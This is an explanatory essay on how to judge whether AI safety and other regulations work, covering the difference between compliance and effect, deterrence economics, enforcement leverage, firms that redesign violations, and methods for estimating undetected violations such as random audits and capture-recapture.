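# Measuring whether AI safety rules work when violations never fully stop

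## What it means for a rule to work when some firms still break it

AI safety rules are laws that require companies to limit the harm their artificial intelligence systems can do, typically by testing the systems, publishing documents about them or reporting accidents. New York City's hiring-algorithm law, passed in 2021, requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have those tools independently audited for bias. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the law's requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places stricter obligations on riskier systems and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose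 models.

Some companies will break AI safety laws, as some break tax and fire codes. Critics call such laws regulation theater, meaning that they create the appearance of safety but little or no actual safety. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, made this charge against one part of SB 53. In the critics' view, firms respond with paper compliance, producing the documents a rule requires without changing the conduct it targets. Judging whether this is true of a particular law first requires a definition of what a rule must do to count as working.

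### From the rule to the harm

Suppose a city enacts a rule that restaurants must keep raw meat below a certain temperature. Officials enforce it by inspecting and investigating restaurants and penalizing violations. Some restaurants may then buy better refrigerators, and if enough do, fewer diners fall ill. The chain runs from rule to enforcement to conduct to harm, and an evaluator can measure something different at each link.

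The rule itself is the easiest to examine, since anyone can read it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades laws on their provisions. For compliance monitoring, it gives its top mark to laws with comprehensive mechanisms that include regular audits and reporting. A law could earn that mark on the day it is enacted, before any audits have taken place.

Enforcement produces plenty of data on inspections, open cases, fines and staff, but these numbers can change for more than one reason. Fines could fall by half because half the offenders started complying or because half the inspectors quit.

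A firm's conduct is harder to observe than its documents. A violation is conduct that a rule forbids, or failure to do what it requires, whether or not anyone detects it, and an agency's files list only the violations that somebody detected. Documents are easy to collect and count, but *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of half a decade of empirical research, warns against relying on them as a substitute for observing conduct. It calls paper compliance "symbolic compliance" and suggests that it may already be emerging in companies that are setting up AI ethics roles, committees and review procedures.

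A rule exists to reduce harm, but harm has many causes besides the conduct the rule governs. Fewer diners might fall ill, for example, because the summer was cool. Compliance can also serve one purpose of a rule and not another. The OECD survey *Regulating for effectiveness* recounts an official review of Britain's requirement that dog owners microchip their pets. More lost dogs got home, which was the main aim, but the review found no evidence that the rules had reduced dog abuse or improved public safety or breeding conditions.

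Evaluators could plan for these difficulties by deciding what they will count while the rule is still being written, but fewer than half of the OECD's members require a method or indicators for measuring a new rule's progress toward its immediate goals. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how American lenders comply with anti-discrimination law, observes that recent calls for evidence-based AI policy mostly concern evidence about the risks, and much less which regulatory designs work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that external checks on whether frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audit exists.

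### Two rules and a hundred firms

The compliance rate is the share of those covered by a rule who obey it. The effect of a rule, by contrast, is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened over the same period without the rule or without its enforcement. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, expresses the same idea in legal terms, calling a law effective when it is a "but-for cause" of later conduct, meaning that the conduct would have been different without the law. The UK government's official evaluation guidance, the *Magenta Book* (2026), uses the counterfactual in the same way.

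Take two rules, each covering 100 firms.

| | Violators without the rule | Violators with the rule | Compliance rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 60 | 25 | 75% | 35 fewer violators |
| Second rule | 5 | 5 | 95% | None |

Suppose two rules each apply to 100 firms. Under the first, 25 firms break the rule, but 60 would have done what it prohibits if it didn't exist. Under the second, only 5 firms break the rule, but the same 5 would have done so anyway. The second rule has the higher compliance rate, yet only the first changed how firms behaved, turning 35 violators into compliers. Counting violators can't show this difference, because a third rule might have 25 violators with it and 25 without it, and its count would match the first rule's.

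The argument depends on the first column, which nobody can observe. The 60 in it is the number of firms that would have broken the first rule that year if the rule had not existed. This may differ from the number that behaved that way the year before, because firms also change their conduct for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, the British government's companion guidance, therefore rates a simple before-and-after comparison as a weak estimate of the counterfactual.

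The size of the effect also depends on the counterfactual. Perhaps ten of the 35 firms began complying when they read the new law, and the other 25 only after inspections started. The effect is then 35 firms compared with having no rule, but the effect of enforcement is 25 firms compared with having a rule that nobody enforces. Both figures are correct, and people arguing about whether "the law" works may be quoting different ones.

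### When the count of violators misleads

Counting violators gives each one equal weight, though they seldom do equal damage. Suppose that 59 of the 60 firms that would break the first rule each do one unit of damage a year without it, while the sixtieth, much larger or more reckless, does 941, for a total of 1,000. If the rule stops 35 of the 59, the number of violators falls by 58 percent, but damage falls by only 3.5 percent, to 965 units, nearly all of it caused by the sixtieth firm. If the rule instead stops the sixtieth firm and 34 of the others, damage falls by 97.5 percent. In both cases 25 violators remain and the compliance rate is 75 percent.

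A compliance rate counts every violator equally, and how much that matters depends on how much more harm some could do than others. It may matter little for rules on restaurants and refrigerators, but for a rule about rare, very large accidents it could matter more than anything else in the evaluation. The OECD recommends that inspectors focus on places where breaches are most likely or would do the most harm, though only 12 of its member countries require enforcement agencies to set priorities by risk. An agency that followed this advice could have a mediocre compliance rate and still prevent most of the damage.

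A count of violations can also understate a rule's effect, because a firm may keep breaking the rule but break it less badly. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that most traffic exceeds speed limits, but that the limits still appear to slow drivers down. A driver who would go 90 without a limit but goes 72 where the limit is 65 still counts as a violator, even though the limit reduced their speed.

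### Two opposite errors

Legal scholars and political scientists who study treaties noticed that countries obey most of what they sign, and began to ask whether signing had changed anything. Much of the confusion they describe about compliance and effect comes from two inferences that run in opposite directions.

Continued violations do not prove that a rule has failed. Meyer credits the international lawyer Peter Spiro with the term "Perfect Compliance Fallacy" for the extreme version of this mistake, which treats individual breaches as proof that international law in general does nothing. Raustiala gives smog in Los Angeles as a counterexample. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days a year, but for 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated fewer than sixty. The city violated the standard throughout, yet its air became much cleaner. Raustiala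 acknowledges that many factors may have contributed, and the drop in bad days does not measure the effect of the Clean Air Act. It does show that the city's continued violations were not proof that the law was ineffective.

Montana is closer to a test, because for part of the 1990s it had no numerical daytime speed limit and told drivers only to be reasonable. Most residents drove much as before. But the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the opening months, and most of the fast drivers came from out of state, according to the study by Robert King and Cass Sunstein that Raustiala cites. So the old limit, though routinely ignored, had probably been restraining a small group of dangerous drivers. Some of the out-of-state drivers may have come to Montana because the limit was gone, which complicates the comparison.

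The other error is to conclude that a rule works because most firms comply with it. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, but Raustiala judges that the quotas changed almost nothing. Even that compliance may have been lower than reported, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. Meyer gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's economy collapsed after 1990 and its emissions fell with it, so by the time Russia ratified the treaty it had already made huge reductions for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

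Luck explains the Russian case, but the whaling case has a more systematic explanation. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates it with school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, not noticing that her own orchestras switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely put much work into agreements they expect to break, so high compliance may mean only that the signatories chose easy commitments. The paper proposes judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much more it demands of governments than they would have done without it, and argues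 that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because governments gain more by cheating on them.

This carries over only in part from states to companies. Raustiala stresses that states consent to the rules that bind them, whereas a legislature can impose a speed limit on drivers who don't want one. Domestic rules should therefore be less likely to require nothing. But when a company writes the standard others will judge it by, as frontier developers do with their voluntary safety frameworks, its position looks much like that of the whaling nations. Even if a company kept every such promise, that would be weak evidence that the promises had an effect until someone had worked out how much they required.

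Meyer sorts rules by whether compliance is high or low and whether effect is high or low, and all four combinations are possible. Some rules with widespread violations are useless, and some rules that nearly everyone obeys do cause that compliance. Raustiala writes that "evidence of compliance without more is largely meaningless", and the same is true of evidence of violations.

### An effect and its cost

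A rule can work, in the sense of changing conduct and reducing harm, and still be a bad rule. The *Magenta Book* treats these as separate inquiries. An impact evaluation estimates what difference a policy made, and a value-for-money evaluation assesses whether the benefits outweigh the costs, including those that are hard to express in money.

Suppose the first rule costs each of the 100 firms $10,000 a year in equipment and paperwork, including the 40 that would have behaved well without it. The total is $1 million. If each prevented violation spares the public $20,000 of harm, the 35 prevented violations are worth $700,000, so the rule costs more than it saves even though it changes conduct as intended. If each spares the public $50,000 of harm, the same 35 prevented violations are worth $1.75 million, well above the cost.

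A rule can also increase the harm it was meant to reduce. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that an infant is safer in a separate airplane seat than on an adult's lap, but it has declined to require one. According to the OECD, the agency reasoned that the extra fare would lead some families to drive instead, which is far more dangerous, and estimated that 60 more people would die on highways for every child the rule saved in the air. Airlines might have complied with such a rule almost perfectly, and by that estimate total deaths would still have risen.

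## Why firms break rules and what makes them stop

Under the first invented rule above, 35 firms stopped doing what the rule forbids and 25 carried on. The standard explanation for such a split comes from the economist Gary Becker. His paper *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have different costs and benefits from other people but need no special motive.

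### The gain, the chance of detection and the penalty

For a firm the condition is short. Let g be what the firm gains by breaking the rule, which is often just the money it saves by not complying. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the violation comes to the enforcer's notice, and let F be the penalty, assuming for now that detection always leads to one. The firm breaks the rule when

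g > p × F

Equivalently, a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the expected penalty (Heyes 1998). Both versions assume a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome. Such a firm would be indifferent between losing $10 million for certain and taking a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million.

Suppose a company would save $50 million by skipping a required safety test, and its managers put the chance of detection at one in five. The penalty must then exceed $250 million for complying to be cheaper on average. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which can't deter this violation on its own, since the company would come out $49 million ahead even if detection were certain. The EU's AI Act ties its maximum fine for makers of general-purpose models to the firm's size, and 3 percent of a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion. With a fine that large,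 the violation stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds about 3.3 percent ($50 million divided by $1.5 billion).

A fine set as a percentage of turnover deters small firms less. A company with a turnover of $1 billion would pay at most $30 million under the same formula, and if it too stood to gain $50 million, no amount of inspection would make the violation unprofitable. The legal maximum is also a poor estimate of F if the agency usually settles for a fraction of it, because F is the penalty the firm expects to pay.

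A rule stops some firms but not others because they gain different amounts from breaking it. Raising p × F from $1 million to $10 million deters every firm whose gain lies between those figures, so the firms that still break the rule are those that gain the most. They may also be the firms that do the most damage, like the reckless sixtieth firm in the earlier example.

### Why the best violation rate is above zero

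Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted", which he admitted was a strange way of asking how much to spend on enforcement. His answer is the level of enforcement that minimizes the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the loss to society from punishment. His Chicago colleague George Stigler made the point more bluntly in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970 (Stigler 1974), which says that a society must forgo complete enforcement for one decisive reason, that enforcement costs money.

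Suppose an agency can hire inspectors for $100,000 each and every violation does $100,000 of harm. Its first ten inspectors cost $1 million and prevent 30 violations, worth $3 million. Ten more would cost another $1 million but prevent only six violations, worth $600,000, because the easy cases are gone. The agency should stop at ten and accept the violations that remain. If each violation did $10 million of harm, preventing the same six would be worth $60 million, and the agency should hire the extra inspectors and probably more after them. So the best violation rate is above zero for most rules, but no particular rate can be justified without an estimate of the harm.

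An agency might try to avoid this cost by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more harshly. In Stigler's example, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine has an expected cost of $100. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine has the same expected cost and needs far fewer inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the agency should lower p almost to zero and raise F enough to keep the expected fine the same.

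Becker suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. Stigler worried that severe punishment for minor crimes would remove what he called marginal deterrence, since a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. He also pointed out that every real system convicts some innocent people. And a firm can't pay more than it owns, so part of a very large fine on a small company could never be collected. A low cap on fines can weaken marginal deterrence too. If a law charged the same $1 million for filing a report late as for hiding a serious accident, the penalty would give a firm no reason to prefer the lesser offence.

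### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, a higher F can make up for a lower p. For a risk-neutral firm, a 20 percent chance of paying $250 million is as bad as a 50 percent chance of paying $100 million. However, Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. In his model, that can happen only if offenders enjoy risk.

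Much later research on street crime supports the courtroom view but refines it. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the evidence in 2013. His *Deterrence* restates the result, that the certainty of apprehension deters crime much more than the severity of what follows. One study he relies on used crime histories from Florida to look for a sudden fall in offending at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts and face much heavier sentences. The estimated fall was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another compared Californians who had two convictions counting toward the state's "three strikes" law with similar people who had narrowly avoided their second. Arrests were about 20 percent lower among people facing 25 years or more for a third conviction. The effect was real, but the prison places it required cost far more than the reduction in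 crime seems to have saved.

Evidence on the police, by contrast, suggests that their presence reduces crime. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime addresses cut total crime calls by 6 to 13 percent. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to companies. Nagin's claim about severity concerns lengthening prison sentences that are already long, where another year adds little deterrence. Many corporate fines are far below that point, and raising a fine from $1 million to $250 million changes the incentive to break a rule in a way that raising a sentence from 20 years to 25 may not. A higher chance of detection also won't deter a firm when the penalty is smaller than the gain, because the violation would be profitable even if detection were certain.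 Nagin makes the related point that when the threat of a short, near-certain spell in jail led people to pay overdue fines in one experiment, certainty worked because the consequence was unpleasant.

Fraud rose less than robbery in Denmark. A patrol car deters robbers who can see it, but most company violations happen out of sight. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of firms under environmental law, describes mixed empirical and experimental evidence on whether the likelihood of punishment deters more than its size.

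### The Harrington puzzle

Many firms obey rules that, under Becker's condition, they should break. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after a 1988 paper by Winston Harrington. According to *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the same problem, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the firms it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply a significant portion of the time.

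Harrington's answer is that an agency can threaten violators with closer scrutiny as well as fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested his model in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In their version, the agency inspects a good group of firms 20 percent of the time and fines violators 50 dollars. It inspects a bad group 50 percent of the time and fines violators 300 dollars. A good-group firm caught violating moves to the bad group, and a bad-group firm found complying has a 90 percent chance of moving back.

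Suppose compliance costs a firm in the bad group 200 dollars a period. If it considered only one period, it would break the rule, because the expected fine is half of 300, or 150 dollars. But a firm that always breaks the rule never leaves the bad group. If it values each future period at 90 percent of the one before, its expected fines add up to 1,500 dollars. It could instead comply until inspectors move it to the good group, then break the rule there until they catch it again. Under the model's formulas, that plan costs about 877 dollars, so the firm complies while in the bad group even though compliance costs more than the expected fine. Economists call this effect enforcement leverage.

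Leverage depends on violators having a realistic chance of release. If a clean inspection gave the firm only a 10 percent chance of release, complying until released would cost about 1,737 dollars, and the firm would do better to go on violating. Even at 90 percent, the firm complies only while it is in the bad group, about 31 percent of the time. Harrington's scheme can therefore explain why firms sometimes comply when fines are low, but it less easily explains why nearly all of them would comply nearly always.

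Cason and Gangadharan gave these choices to 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. In the 200-dollar case, the model predicts that nobody in the good group complies and everybody in the bad group does. The students complied 11 percent of the time in the good group and 63 percent in the bad one, so the threat of scrutiny increased compliance, but by less than the model predicts. Field studies are broadly consistent. Eric Helland's work on American pulp and paper mills found that mills caught in violation were inspected more often for one or two quarters, and a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's conclusions assume identical firms and an agency that knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without those assumptions.

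Other explanations add costs that Becker's condition leaves out. A firm that an agency catches may lose customers, face private lawsuits or, as companies exposed for accounting fraud often do, lose the trust of investors. Call all of those losses R. A firm may also dislike breaking the law whether or not anyone finds out, because its managers are honest or its industry frowns on it. Call that cost N. The firm then breaks the rule when

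g > p × (F + R) + N

With the $50 million gain, a one-in-five chance of detection and a $1 million cap, R would have to reach $249 million to deter the violation if N were zero. R could conceivably be that large for a company that sells mainly on its reputation for safety, but not for one whose customers never hear of the violation.

Cason and Gangadharan also mention that a firm that can comply cheaply may do so to encourage regulators to tighten the standard for rivals that can't. *Regulatory dealing* instead models an agency that overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere, so a record of leniency may be part of how the agency gets firms to comply.

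These accounts predict different effects from a change in enforcement. If firms comply because they fear scrutiny, cutting the inspection budget should raise violations. If they comply because of N, the cut should change very little, and the agency contributes little to a high compliance rate.

### When one firm's penalty changes another's conduct

Firms don't know p and F, so they guess, and they revise their guesses when they see what happens to other firms. Tyler (2024) reports that people's estimates of the risk often but not always affect how much they break rules. Deterrence is obedience caused by the prospect of being caught and penalized. Because firms learn from each other's experience, researchers distinguish specific deterrence, which acts on the firm that the agency penalized, from general deterrence, which acts on other firms.

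The clearest measurement of how a fine affects the offender compared with other firms comes from paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report their water pollution to regulators every month. Between 1988 and 1996 the authorities imposed only 24 fines for the pollutants in question, averaging $48,000. After a fine on any mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across the state in the following year, and by about 27 percent in the year after that. The estimated drop for the fined mill itself was only slightly larger, at 67 percent, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

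A $48,000 fine is trivial for a large mill, so the money can't have caused the drop in violations. Shimshack and Ward attribute the drop to the regulator's reputation, since a fine shows every mill in the state that the regulator is willing to impose one. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on violations, and an additional inspection reduced them much less than an additional fine did.

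An evaluator who compared the fined mills with other mills in the same state would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that fines don't work, even though both groups had cut their violations by roughly two-thirds.

The mills broke their limits in only about one monthly reading in eighty, so a two-thirds reduction is less than one percentage point. The estimate also rests on a small number of fines by eight authorities. If regulators tend to fine after unusually bad spells, some of the improvement would have come without the fine. Shimshack and Ward found that a mill's bad spells fade within about three months, while a fine arrives on average more than five months after the violation, which partly addresses this concern. The mills reported their own pollution, but their figures were no worse in months when an inspector was present, which is some evidence against systematic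 lying.

Company size may matter too. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that among paper mills in the 1980s, those owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

Publicity can deter violations, as fines do. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. The policy covered fines of at least $40,000, according to the magazine Safety+Health, and the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the $41,000 case. Comparing what happened around workplaces just above and just below the cutoff separates the effect of the press release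 from that of the violation.

Other workplaces substantially improved their compliance after an OSHA press release, and their workers had fewer injuries. The trade outlet ProSales puts the improvement at 73 percent. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to match the effect of a single release.

This seems to conflict with the mills' indifference to formal notices, since a press release takes no money from the employer. The difference is probably that a notice goes to the mill, while a press release reaches employees and other employers they might work for. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improve to avoid costly responses from workers. In the notation above, publicity raises R. It should have less effect where nobody hears about the violation, and an American Economic Association article on the study notes that weaker unions and struggling local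 newspapers might shrink the effect.

### What the reviews of corporate deterrence find

Two well-measured successes don't establish that deterrence generally works on companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) set out to cover all published and unpublished studies of legal and administrative strategies for controlling corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by much the same team, combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Laws alone and punishment alone had no statistically significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy alone did deter them significantly, but that result varied with the type of study and the way the effect was calculated.

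That result is discouraging for anyone who expects a new statute to change conduct by itself, but Becker's condition may explain it. Passing a law can raise the penalty F on paper without changing the probability p. Prosecutions may also be too rare for firms to see a pattern in them, whereas firms can learn from regular visits by regulators. The review leans toward recommending a mix of tools, and compares this to a police approach to gang violence in which officers warn gang members that after any shooting, the whole group will face every available legal penalty.

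The null results, however, are weak evidence of no effect. Schell-Busey and colleagues ask researchers to define "corporate crime" more consistently, and the category covers conduct as different as pollution and fraud. Braithwaite, a leading scholar of business regulation, praises the number of useful studies they found in his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), but says these have limits for most of the tests in the analysis. The evidence database 3ie, which grades reviews for reliability, gives high confidence to the 2014 review and low confidence to the 2016 one. The averages therefore make it hard to say how much a typical corporate penalty deters, but the studies of mills and workplaces show that deterrence can be large where firms can see the enforcer act.

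### Firms that change the violation

Firms can also alter their conduct to keep the gain from a violation while avoiding detection, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem when the regulator can only test an AI service from outside. It proposes licences whose value depends on the test results, priced so that the provider of a failing model can't expect to earn back its entry fee. The scheme can work only if every random mixture of failing models also fails.

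Suppose a rule demands at least 70 percent accuracy for men and for women. One model scores 95 percent for men and 55 percent for women, and another has the scores reversed. Both break the rule. A provider that sends each user to one of the two at random scores 75 percent for both groups and passes without improving either model.

Other firms wait until the regulator catches them and then redesign. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, model a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it into a modified violation, which the regulator must then detect afresh. With a limit on the size of sanctions, the game has three equilibria, meaning stable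 patterns in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour:

- Full compliance: the firm never starts the harmful conduct.
- Harm until recognition: the firm starts, and stops for good once the regulator catches it.
- Persistent redesign: the firm starts, and answers each sanction with a new version.

The paper is theoretical and has no data from real enforcement, but an example with invented numbers illustrates its argument. Suppose the conduct earns the firm $10 million a month, the sanction is $5 million and a redesign costs $15 million. Each new version must then earn $20 million to cover the redesign and the sanction, which takes two months. If the regulator takes longer than two months on average to catch each version, the firm keeps redesigning; if it is faster, the firm stops when caught. The first version needs no redesign and has to cover only the sanction, so the firm refrains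 from the start only if the regulator catches violations within half a month on average.

| Average time to detection | Firm's best choice | Cases in a year | Months of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Redesign each time | 1.2 | 12 |
| 5 months | Redesign each time | 2.4 | 12 |
| 3 months | Redesign each time | 4 | 12 |
| 1.5 months | Stop when caught | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 week | Comply | 0 | 0 |

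Cutting detection time from ten months to three more than triples the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion, and their main warning about small investments in AI monitoring is that they reduce harm only once they cross the threshold. Below it, the regulator catches the same firm again and again. In Becker's model, a rise in p deters at least the firms near the margin. Here the firm stays just as harmful until detection is fast enough to make its next redesign unprofitable. The three-month regulator would therefore report record enforcement while preventing no harm, and the one-week regulator would have no enforcement to report because it deters the firm.

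AI also helps the firm. In this example, if it cuts the cost of a redesign from $15 million to $5 million, a new version pays for itself in one month instead of two, and the regulator has to be twice as fast to get the same result.

Human reviewers can also be the bottleneck. Suppose an AI monitor flags conduct, but staff must confirm each flag before the agency acts, and they can check 100 flags a month. If 90 of every 100 flags are false alarms, staff confirm ten violations a month. If a new monitor doubles the number of flags at the same error rate, they still confirm ten, and the queue grows. If it instead cuts false alarms to 45 of every 100 flags, they confirm 55. Jin and colleagues conclude that when reviewers are scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as how intensively the system monitors.

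## Estimating violations that go undetected

Case counts like those in the redesign example mislead because they combine how often firms break a rule with how often somebody notices:

detected violations = true violations × detection probability

Suppose firms commit 200 violations in a year and the agency learns of 10 percent of them, so it records 20. The next year, violations fall to 120, but the agency has more inspectors and learns of 25 percent, so it records 30. Someone who saw only the agency's figures could conclude that violations rose by 50 percent, when they fell by 40 percent.

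Recorded cases show the true trend in violations only if the probability of detecting one stays the same, and a new rule usually changes that probability. Inspectors start visiting, the public learns where to complain, and some laws, such as California's SB 53, require firms to report their own incidents. Recorded cases may therefore rise after a rule takes effect even if the rule is working.

Dividing the recorded cases by the detection probability gives an accurate estimate of total violations only if that probability is accurate. If detection in the second year had reached only 15 percent instead of 25, the same 30 cases would imply 200 violations and no improvement. Researchers have four main ways to estimate how many violations go unrecorded.

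### Random audits

Agencies usually inspect where they expect trouble, which helps them catch violators but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many there are. Suppose an agency covers 1,000 firms, inspects the 50 with the most complaints and finds 30 violators. Applying that rate to all 1,000 firms would give an estimate of 600, which is probably too high. If the agency instead inspects 50 firms chosen at random and finds 5 violators, the estimate is 100, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 220.

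The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses this method to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of individual tax returns and scales the results up to the whole population. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives an estimated average gap of $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, with taxpayers paying about 85 percent of what they owed voluntarily and on time. The audits also show that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income when employers or others report most of it to the IRS, and about 55 percent when nobody else reports much of it.

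A sample of tax returns can't include people who never file one, so the IRS has to estimate their unpaid tax separately, and it has found no reliable way to do this for corporations. A small sample can also miss violations entirely. If one firm in a hundred breaks a rule, 50 random inspections will find no violators about 60 percent of the time. The IRS audited about 45,000 returns for its first sample, in 2001. It later cut the number to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year, partly by pooling three years of data, and it now expects to audit about 4,000.

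Random audits are also slow. The IRS published its 2014–2016 estimate in October 2022. For later years it has only projections, including its figure of $696 billion for 2022, and these generally assume that compliance rates have not changed since the old audits. When Congress gave the IRS tens of billions of dollars in 2022, the agency's plan defined success as a smaller tax gap than there would have been without the money. A projection that holds compliance constant cannot show whether the money had that effect. An update due in fall 2025 was delayed, and Barry Johnson argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay will make it harder to judge recent changes in tax law and staffing.

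The method also assumes that auditors find every violation in the cases they examine and report it truthfully. Some auditors report falsely, and honest ones miss violations. Examining the same cases again can show how much they miss, as state auditors did with 32 employers covered by New York City's hiring-algorithm law. In 1976, IRS examiners with access to records that ordinary auditors lacked re-examined a set of returns and found considerable evasion that the first audits had missed.

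### Comparing examiners

Detection-controlled estimation tries to measure the violations that examiners miss, without needing a second examination. It relies on the fact that some examiners find more than others. The economist Jonathan Feinstein used it on more than 1,000 inspections of American nuclear plants in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989), then set out the method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990).

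Suppose two tax examiners each audit a large batch of similar returns. Examiner A finds evasion in 30 percent of them and examiner B in 15 percent. Because the batches are similar, B must be missing at least half of the evaders. If A misses nobody, 30 percent of taxpayers evade.

The full method does this for many examiners at once, with two linked equations. In the version that Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied to IRS audits, they are roughly:

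- evasion = an amount that depends on the taxpayer's income, tax rate, type of business and so on, plus chance, and never below zero
- share detected = a fraction that depends on the examiner and the complexity of the return, plus chance, and always between 0 and 1

Only the product of the two appears in the data. A return on which the examiner found nothing may belong to an honest taxpayer or to an evader whom the examiner missed, so its probability is

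P(no evasion) + P(evasion) × P(examiner finds none of it)

A computer then searches for the weights in both equations that make the audit results most likely. In each year's data, Feinstein estimated a separate detection rate for each of the 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 cases. On average they found about half of the evasion, so the true total was about 1.95 times the detected total, with a margin of about 1.6 to 2.4.

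The IRS now applies the same technique to its random audits. According to GAO, this raises the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, a multiplier of 1.92, close to Feinstein's from three decades earlier. The correction is much larger for income that is easy to hide. The estimate roughly quadruples for partnerships and similar businesses, from $6 billion to $25 billion, but rises only from $24 billion to $28 billion for the earned income tax credit.

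Nearly half of that $278 billion is therefore evasion that no examiner found, and the example of A and B shows the main reason to doubt the estimate. If A also misses 40 percent of evaders, the true rate is 50 percent, not 30, but the audit results would be the same. The data show how good examiners are relative to each other, but the model has to infer how good the best ones are from its statistical assumptions. Feinstein warns that in the extreme case, frequent evasion with poor detection produces the same data as rare evasion with good detection. Feinstein also called one of the 1991 results "somewhat troubling". Overstated deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to catch than unreported income, but the model estimated that examiners caught a smaller share of them.

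Feinstein estimated that underreporting by people who filed returns lost the government $47 billion in tax for 1982. The IRS had estimated $46.2 billion using a different method, based largely on the 1976 re-examinations. This agreement is probably the best evidence that these estimates are about right, at least for the kinds of evasion that both methods can detect.

If every examiner misses the same trick, the method misses it too. In an IRS pilot on taxpayers with incomes above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did. False accusations against honest taxpayers can also push the estimate up, because the model may treat them as a sign of the examiner's skill and adjust other examiners' results to match. GAO found that the IRS had not looked into why its examiners miss so much, and that officials in the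 division that conducts the audits were unfamiliar with the method.

### Overlapping lists

When nobody can audit at random but two organisations have each kept a list of incidents, capture-recapture estimates the total from how much the lists overlap. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by tagging one catch, releasing it, and later checking how many fish in a second catch have tags.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 40 incidents and a group of journalists has a list of 30, with 12 incidents on both. The regulator's list contains 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40 percent. If the journalists' incidents are typical of all incidents, the regulator has recorded 40 percent of the total too. Its 40 incidents are then 40 percent of 100:

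total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 were on neither.

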